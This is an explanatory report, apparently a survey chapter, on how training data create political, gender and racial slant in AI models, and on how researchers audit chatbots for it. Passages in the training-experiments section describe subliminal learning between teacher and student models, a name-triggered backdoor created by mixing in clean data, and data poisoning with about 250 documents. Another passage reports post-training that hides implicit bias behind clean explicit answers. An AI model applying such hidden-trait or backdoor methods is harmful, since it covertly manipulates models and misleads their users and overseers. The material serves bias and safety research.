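The value of *r* is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in the outputs that a straight line can predict from the data.

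Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The percentages in the training data correlated strongly with those in the model's outputs right after pretraining. Women were rarer in Dolma than in the US workforce, and slightly rarer still in the model's texts. Thaler and colleagues call this last step amplification, but they measured the average change in women's share, so a drop among homemakers would count towards it just as a drop among engineers would, even though the drop among homemakers would weaken the stereotype.

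A correlation also does not measure whether the levels match. Suppose that women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of three occupations in the data, and 5%, 20% and 35% in the outputs. Then *r* is exactly 1, although women's share of every occupation is less than half as large in the outputs as in the data.

Counting words can also reveal biases other than gender. For Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the raw material was pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". They measured how strongly two words go together in the pretraining text by their pointwise mutual information,

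PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) P(*v*)) ],

which is 1 if the words appear near each other twice as often as chance would produce. The difference between PMI(Italy, lazy) and PMI(Italy, diligent) gives the slant of the text, and the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences give the slant of the model. A model might favour a sentence merely because it contains a commoner word, so the researchers removed the effects of word frequency and sentence length before correlating the two. The correlation remained positive in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, for most types of bias.

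### Who appears in the pictures

With image models, researchers also have to establish who is in each picture. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a collection of 400 million captioned web images. Three AI models labelled the apparent gender and race of people in a sample. The researchers trained a classifier on the labels the models agreed on, then used it to label almost 200 million people. Two human annotators checked 648 images. The classifier never mistook a man for a woman or the reverse, though it sometimes guessed from clothing when the annotators found the gender unclear. For race, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 between the classifier and the humans and 0.65 between the two humans.

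About 42% of the people in the dataset were men and 35% were women. In images whose captions contained a crime-related word, men appeared 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. The excess was 51% for people who looked black and 206% for people who looked Middle Eastern.

Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with two kinds of model, using a list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", compiled by Guilbeault and colleagues. For each category, they took the captions that contained the word and calculated how many of the matching images showed women, leaving out images that showed both sexes. They then tested whether CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a text fits an image, rated the word as a better fit for pictures of women than for pictures of men. The correlation with the training data (*r*) was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the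 test pictures. When they had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each category, the correlation was 0.80.

The paper reports that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure is R², the share of the variation between categories that the fit explains, so it does not mean that 60–70% of the slant of a word such as "sailor" comes from the data and the rest from the model. Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from the data too, because a word can pick up a gender indirectly from other words that often appear with it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only one to three percentage points more. Stable Diffusion was also trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, so LAION-400M was a stand-in for its actual training data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions naming these categories accompanied images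 of non-white people.

### Matching the prompts to the captions

Comparing training data with outputs can itself create a gap between them. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's images of 62 occupations with its training images. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the images of engineers that the model generated. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images, which looks like substantial amplification.

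However, people who write captions tend to mention someone's sex when it is unexpected. Captions stated the person's sex for 68% of the training images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't state the person's sex, so the generated images should be compared with training images whose captions don't state it either. Women appeared in 40% of the training images of engineers whose captions stated the person's sex, and in 10% of those whose captions didn't, the same percentage as in the generated images.

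Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to their prompts, and the amplification shrank each time.

| Training captions used for comparison | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those without gendered words | 8.66 |
| Only those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar to the prompts and without gendered words | 4.35 |
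| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because when a caption mentions a woman, the model almost always draws one. For captions without gendered words, the figure was 2.05. Some amplification may therefore be real, but most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing different kinds of text. Small changes to a prompt can also reverse the gender balance. "A portrait photo of an attorney" mostly produced men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly produced women.

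The same problem may affect the text studies. If people write "female engineer" more often than "male engineer", Dolma will contain more female engineers than a neutral prompt should produce, and the slight amplification in OLMo might shrink if the comparison used matched sentences. Mismatched captions could also explain some of the variation that Girrbach and colleagues could not predict.

### Political content

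Researchers who look for political slant have to classify whole documents, because no single word marks a political position the way "she" marks a gender. In the broadest such study, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose training data don't overlap. They drew random samples of about 200,000 to 500,000 documents from most of the datasets, left out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They told the labelling models, for example, that the right tends to write "death tax" and the left "estate tax".

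In every dataset, more than 93% of the documents were neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. The last column of the table shows how closely each dataset's policy positions match those of the model trained on it.

| Dataset | Model and stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | *r* with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
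| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Example replies | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Ranked answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

To obtain the policy positions, Ceron and colleagues used another language model to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. These were environmental protection, a larger welfare state, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, restrained public spending, law and order, and restrictions on migration. Each dataset's score on an issue was

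(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

which runs from −1 to 1. In The Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, so its score was 0.54.

To test the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one calling for free childcare at least three days a week. They reworded and negated each statement, varied the instructions, and collected 2,160 answers per statement, so that a model that agreed with everything would not appear to hold a position. The data and the models mostly leaned the same way, in favour of welfare, environmental protection and a liberal society, and against free-market economics and restrictions on migration. Both leaned only weakly on law and order.

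The average correlation was very high (0.88), but each correlation is based on only eight points, one for each policy. Falcon 2's 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's includes zero, partly because many of its answers were unusable. Pythia also slightly favoured restricting migration, while The Pile leaned slightly against restricting it.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used more data points, 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched the training data for documents about each case, had the language model Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the ruling, and asked eight models for their verdicts. The verdicts of two post-trained versions of OLMo correlated with the ratings of the Dolma documents at 0.57 and 0.63, which is fairly strong but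 well below 0.9.

### When the slant appears

OLMo 3 leaned in the same direction on all eight issues after pretraining as it did after post-training, though on two of them it had no significant position after pretraining. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between training data and output is already there by the end of pretraining. They could follow only this one model through every stage, and a model that has only been pretrained often fails to answer questions properly, which makes its positions look weaker.

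The post-training data contained less political material than the pretraining data, but that material was more one-sided. Common topics in the example replies have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect". Some of the text that the classifier labeled left-leaning may therefore be there to teach the model not to insult people.

Yahia and colleagues could measure bias earlier in training because they compared the probabilities of two sentences, which doesn't require the model to answer anything. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotyping rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The correlation with the pretraining text also appeared early and lasted through post-training. The researchers then disrupted the part of the model's input that names the group and restored the model's internal signals one position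 at a time. Signals from before post-training brought back the stereotyped preference about as well as signals from after it.

Yet post-training can change what a model writes. Gadhia and Hoyle found that each stage of OLMo 3's post-training raised the odds that the model would make a character female. Thaler and colleagues also found women better represented in the post-trained versions of OLMo 7B, although they had to prompt these versions with questions instead of unfinished sentences. These findings are compatible with a stable correlation, because post-training could increase the share of women in every occupation while the model still makes nurses female more often than engineers.

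### Other explanations for a match

The measuring tools are also biased. On a test set of news articles, the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true surplus of left-leaning documents may be larger than the table shows. It also labelled about 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. It must make this mistake less often on ordinary web text, since it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right. But even a 1% error rate on neutral documents would account for about a sixth of that 6%.

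As a check, the researchers counted documents from well-known news outlets, whose political leaning was based on human ratings of their articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of these documents. This supports the direction of the slant, but the check was not fully independent of the classifier, because the researchers counted only documents it had already labelled left or right. The list of outlets also contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

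A more serious problem arises when the model used to label the data is also the model being tested, or part of it. Llama 3 70B rated the documents for Xu and colleagues and was also one of the eight models they tested. If it tends to rate ambiguous documents as supporting the rulings it gives, its answers will match the ratings partly because it produced both. Similarly, Seshadri and colleagues used a CLIP model to label gender in both training and generated images, and Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to process prompts.

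Datasets also resemble one another. The positions of the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues studied correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model will match almost any of them. If *a* is the correlation between two datasets and *b* is the correlation between the first dataset and a model, then the correlation between the second dataset and the model is at least

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

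Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.956, and OLMo 3 correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92. OLMo 3 must therefore correlate at 0.76 or more with RefinedWeb, which it was not trained on. With eight issues, even a correlation of 0.76 is statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem. GPT-4o, whose training data are secret, correlated significantly with three open datasets. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not match the tested versions of its own training data, perhaps because its views came from text in other languages. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with its approximate training data and at 0.48 with Democratic voters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

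Finally, a third factor may influence both the training data and the model's answers. Before post-training, there are few candidates, because society can influence the model only through its training data. The open question is which feature of the data matters. The share of left-leaning documents might be a proxy for another feature, such as more text from universities or a more formal style. After post-training, there are more candidates, because the same developers choose the texts, write the rules for good answers and decide which replies to reward. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations are "associative rather than causal".

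Models can differ even when they learn from the same data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia trained on the same text with different random seeds, which affect details such as a model's starting values. The overall stereotype score varied by only four percentage points, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19 points, or 14 of the 72 sentence pairs in that category. Researchers who compare a single model with its training data can mistake this random variation for an effect of the data.

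### Why closed models are out of reach

Researchers can't make these comparisons for the best-known commercial chatbots. As Xu and colleagues point out, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose very little about their training data, often not even its size or sources. Without the data, researchers can't sample it, count what it contains, or match their prompts to the training text as Seshadri and colleagues did. Even open systems can contain closed parts. Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with OpenAI's CLIP model, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of Stable Diffusion's bias comes from CLIP, because CLIP's training data is not public.

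Researchers can search open datasets as a substitute for a model's own training data, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media, but a match is weak evidence when most large datasets lean the same way. Researchers can also infer the source of a bias from the model's outputs. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that models from different companies produce many of the same harmful stereotypes, and suggests that the models "likely inherited" them from shared pretraining data and similar post-training. That is plausible, but overlapping outputs can't show how much pretraining data and post-training each contributed.

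## Training experiments that change the data and measure the output

To test whether training data cause a slant, a researcher can train two identical copies of a model on different texts, with the same settings, and ask both the same questions. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference in the answers comes from the texts. Comparisons of existing data and outputs can't rule out other causes this way. But the experiment doesn't show which feature of the texts caused the difference. Left- and right-wing articles, for example, differ in vocabulary and subject as well as political slant.

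Ideally both copies would start untrained, but that requires a complete pretraining run for each version of the data, which few researchers can afford for a large model. Most therefore use small models or train a finished one further. Some continue the pretraining on new text, while others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. To save computing power, many use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. A finished model already has whatever slant its earlier data gave it, so experiments that start from one measure how much the new text changes that slant.

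### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In an early demonstration, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used six similarly sized collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, three from news sites and three from Reddit. They filtered out hateful posts to test the effect of respectable partisan text.

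The researchers measured the results with the Political Compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to calculate an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they gave it "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote replies, which another program classified.

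The models generally moved towards the politics of their new training texts. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.61 on the economic scale. News moved it by 0.64 and 0.90 points respectively. Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extreme model by using more partisan text and training for longer, but could not.

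They then trained each version of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples. On hate speech against black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored 86.2 and the right-leaning version 86.9. The left-leaning versions were also stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets than from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. The gaps in hate speech detection are small, but they show that partisan text can affect a model's performance even when nobody asks for its opinion.

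The Political Compass is an unreliable measure, however. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four chat models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral. Neutral text changed the scores about as often as political text. Llama 3's social score, for example, shifted significantly after training on all four neutral datasets and three of the four political ones. A shift after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed the politics of its data. The difference between models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning text in Feng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because a shift that any text would cause should affect both alike.

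### How much slanted data it takes

Fine-tuning on very little text can give a large commercial model a political slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 questions about economics, in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the resulting models about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. An LLM judge rated the answers on a political scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning set moved the answers 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved them 0.168 to the left. Fine-tuning on just 50 answers that treated individual workplace complaints as systemic problems moved the model 0.152 to the left.

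Word association may explain part of this. When Graham and colleagues asked the models to choose physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the original GPT-4.1 chose "right", "clockwise" and similar options 47% of the time. The figure was 54% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 42% for the one trained on left-leaning economics. The political shifts also appeared in forced-choice questions that needed no LLM judge. They were smaller in an open model, Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

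Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data weakened the effect unevenly. The left-trained model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten political and social categories, while the right-trained model differed significantly in only two.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the dose more finely. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, set some aside for testing, and reworded each of the others 25 times. From these they built eleven datasets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three models that had only been through pretraining, and calculated an agreement score for each:

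agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers).

A model that copied its data faithfully would score 0.7 after training on a dataset with 70% Democratic answers. On questions covered in training, all three models gave scores more lopsided than their data, which is bias amplification. The same happened when Liu and colleagues compared people by education and by religion. Always choosing the most probable answer can turn a narrow majority into a complete one, but this doesn't fully explain the amplification, which remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction but less, and the shift levelled off once the training mix was more lopsided than 70 to 30.

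### Slant from data without politics

A model can also become slanted after training on data with no apparent slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each of four datasets of true and false statements about science, well-known people and places, and everyday life. The twelve models learned to score true statements above false ones. They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the twelve gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

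Fulay and colleagues searched the four datasets for political content, which made up about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones merely shared a style, such as using more negations. A simple program that uses only short runs of words reproduced the slant for one dataset but not for the other three.

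Some left-leaning statements may have scored higher because they were closer to the facts. That could explain the slant on climate change, but the models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. They favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. The slant could also come from Pythia's pretraining text, The Pile, in which Ceron and colleagues found a surplus of left-leaning documents. Training on facts might then have brought out an association the model already had. Either way, political content in the truthfulness data did not cause the slant.

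In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs a "teacher" model to love cats and has it continue sequences of numbers. The researcher discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and trains a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

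Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher differs from the starting model by a small change in its weights, δ. This alters the teacher's outputs by approximately *J*δ, where *J* is a matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. If the student learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. This step can't point away from δ, because

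δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = ‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's weights move towards the teacher's, and training on the numbers can also give the student the teacher's preference for cats. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments suggest that a shared starting point strengthens the effect but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students and compared them with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. They counted how often a student liked the teacher's animal more than every control did. For small Pythia models the results were:

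| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Someone who counted the numbers could also have noticed an unusual pattern in the data, but would not have known that it was related to cats. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number first in a sequence. In Pythia, this preserved 40–92% of the effect.

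Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA.

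It is also unclear whether training on numbers can pass on a political opinion. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard procedure worked in only one of four models, and failed for a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans". Liu and colleagues passed survey opinions from teacher models to students, including students from other model families, through training data without explicit opinion questions. But ordinary task data can contain meaningful words, so their result doesn't require a hidden signal in numbers.

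### When clean data strengthen the effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data to a slanted set strengthened its effect, though this would normally be expected to weaken it. They had a teacher model that answered only in German write 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for other users. The new student answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. It had learned a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

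Training for longer on the 5,000 sequences alone did not produce any German. The effect does not depend on subliminal learning either. In another experiment, the slanted examples paired Michael with obsolete names of American birds, which can lead a model to write like someone from the 19th century. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B wrote this way in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 examples that paired other users with modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%.

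Their explanation is that in the slanted data the task and the name always occur together, so the model can link German to either. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change, and has no effect in an ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number sequences. The clean examples contain the same task without the German teacher's influence, which leaves only the name to explain the difference. A simple regression model gives the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the name:

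*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ is the number of slanted examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean task resembles the slanted one, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* is the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and *c*, which is much larger, is its resistance to linking the trait to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 slanted examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with *q* = 1 raises it to 0.76. These figures are close to the observed 0% and 72%, although the researchers did not derive the constants independently. In the formula, clean data make no difference if *q* is 0. This matches the experiment, in which general instruction data produced no German.

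This also means that a developer can't show that a dataset is harmless by training a model on only that dataset. Clarke and colleagues studied languages, personas and misbehaviour rather than politics. But if a developer mixed one outlet's slanted articles with balanced articles on the same subjects, a model might similarly learn to reproduce the slant only when a prompt resembles that outlet's style. Standard test questions then wouldn't reveal the slant.

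### What post-training removes, hides or adds

The example replies used early in post-training can change a model's positions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two popular datasets and regularly tested their views on 11 topics. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with an older ChatGPT that often stayed neutral. Training on it made a small Llama 3 model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and the model came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training. The other dataset, Alpaca, which a language model wrote, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

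Developers then usually train the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This generally changed the models' positions less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that both answers in a standard pair often take the same side, so the model learns little about which side to prefer. When they wrote pairs that took opposite sides, the same kind of training changed the models' positions.

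Removing a slant can be harder than adding one. Liu and colleagues gave eleven copies of a Llama model different slants, from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then tried to remove the slants with further training. Training on a roughly even mix of Republican and Democratic example answers brought every copy back to balance. Training on a balanced set of preference pairs left the slants almost intact, and the most slanted copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some copies never reached balance with a method that samples several of the model's own answers and rewards the better ones. This may be because a model that always gives the Republican answer produces no Democratic answer to reward.

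Post-training can also suppress open prejudice without removing the association behind it, as Resnik suspected. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. The model's rate of explicit racial bias fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. In an indirect test, the model had to assign the words "black" and "white" to negative words. An unbiased model would choose "black" half the time, but this model's rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The study's explanation is that post-training made the model less sensitive to race. The model may no longer have read "black" as a reference to people, so it did not avoid the biased answer. When the prompts included racial names, the rate was only 38.5%.

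*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found no such increase in two much smaller Llama models. Explicit bias declined during post-training, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed about the same. Both studies show that a model can pass a direct test and fail an indirect one, but their results differ on whether post-training makes the hidden bias worse.

Post-training may also add political slant. Fulay and colleagues found that three published reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all favoured left-leaning statements. Training a chatbot to score well on such a model could push it left. They also cite an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models leaned further right before post-training than after it. However, Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned left on most issues after pretraining, so the stage at which a slant appears probably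 varies from model to model.

### From small models to commercial chatbots

The GPT-4.1 result shows that neither size nor a company's own post-training protects a model from slanted data. The experiment also resembles what businesses do when they fine-tune a commercial model on their own documents. It is weaker evidence of how the original training data shaped the model, because Graham and colleagues' examples came last in training, all leaned the same way, and the model went through them four times. In pretraining, partisan documents make up only around 5% of the text, come from both sides, and are followed by a long post-training.

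Further pretraining of older models, which Waight and colleagues also did with Llama 2 and Chinese state news, is closer to the original training process, but it too starts from a finished model. Most shifts in Feng and colleagues' experiment were small, which may be because the effects of the first round of pretraining are hard to change. If so, experiments of this kind would underestimate the influence of the original data.

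Researchers also cannot assume that the effect is proportional to the share of slanted text. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. But a backdoor usually relies on a rare trigger that no other document contradicts, whereas training data contains millions of competing opinions about taxes or immigration.

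These experiments show that slanted data can slant a model, including a commercial one, but they give no reliable estimate of how much of a commercial chatbot's default slant comes from its pretraining text. A direct test would pretrain two large models from scratch on collections that differ only in their slant, then give both the same post-training, and none of these experiments did that.

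## Auditing the slant of deployed chatbots

Researchers who can't see a chatbot's training data can still audit its outputs by sending it prompts and studying the answers. This method works on any chatbot the public can use, including commercial ones whose developers keep their data secret. An audit can establish whether the answers are slanted, but the result depends heavily on what the researchers ask and who rates the replies.

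### Political questionnaires

The oldest way to audit a chatbot is to give it a test written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all but Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted. Such tests are inexpensive and score chatbots and people on the same scale, but a single run shows only how a model responded to one wording in one format.

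In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the test setup affects a model's score on the Political Compass. They tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each version of a model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other settings, then averaged the scores. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, phrasing of the instructions and answer format all significantly affected the score.

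The researchers split the variation in a model's score *C* into two parts, where *s* is one combination of settings:

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*]).

A chatbot's answers to a political test can vary randomly when the prompt stays the same, and its average position can move when the prompt changes. Someone who runs the test only once can't separate either effect from a real political lean.

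The scoring also causes problems. The official formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's website. Of the 62 statements, 18 affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Switching between the extreme answers to an economic statement moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social statement moves the social score by 0.47. Random answers average out at the centre, so a small model that barely understands the statements can look moderate.

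### Writing tasks

Few users ask a chatbot whether it agrees or strongly agrees with something, but many ask it to write for them. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, built a test from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and kept the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This gives

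212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

The test covered ten models and 1,000 of the writing requests. A language model rated each text on a five-point scale, from only favourable to only unfavourable. A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts about the neutral version received the same rating.

Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, and was neutral on 69 of them. Its other 111 stances were not all partisan, since they include issues such as racism and domestic violence, where hardly anyone wants balance. But it also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

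Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered questions about 20 of the same issues on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour), the models were on average 0.27 away from the Democrats and 0.77 away from the Republicans. On some issues the models went further than either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. The 20 issues were chosen only because they appeared in both the study and iSideWith, and people who answer questions on a political website may not be typical voters.

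Users could usually override a model's default stance. When the prompt described an issue as good, GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly favourable texts on 167 of the 212 issues, and when the prompt described it as bad, the model wrote mainly unfavourable ones on 197. It often added an unrequested point for the other side. The stronger a model's default stance, the harder it was to make the model write the opposite.

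Even when a test is based on real prompts, its results depend on how researchers assemble them. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) extended IssueBench to tasks other than writing assistance. In that study, prompts written entirely by a language model seemed as realistic as real ones and gave more accurate estimates of stance than templates with the issue's name inserted.

### Paired prompts and the developers' own tests

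In a third design, researchers send a chatbot two prompts that differ in one feature, such as the party they mention, and compare the answers. They only have to decide that the prompts deserve equal treatment.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In one pair, the first prompt concerns Democratic healthcare policies and the second concerns Republican ones. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

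| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four about equal. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the result, so the table compares particular configurations, not the underlying models alone.

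A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had presented a test that scores each answer separately. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 rates the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 (unbiased) to 1. The worst scores of two older models were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

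OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on unrelated subjects, such as recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were about politics, as many as one in ten political responses could show signs of bias. Neither company's overall scores show which side a model favours.

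Later tests show that a chatbot's score depends heavily on the definition of fairness. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran Anthropic's test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Grok 4.3 only 53%. They then ran their own stricter test, in which a model has to praise and criticise each member of 50 pairs, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 got 38% on one of the test's scores, which measures whether the two answers use similar language and framing.

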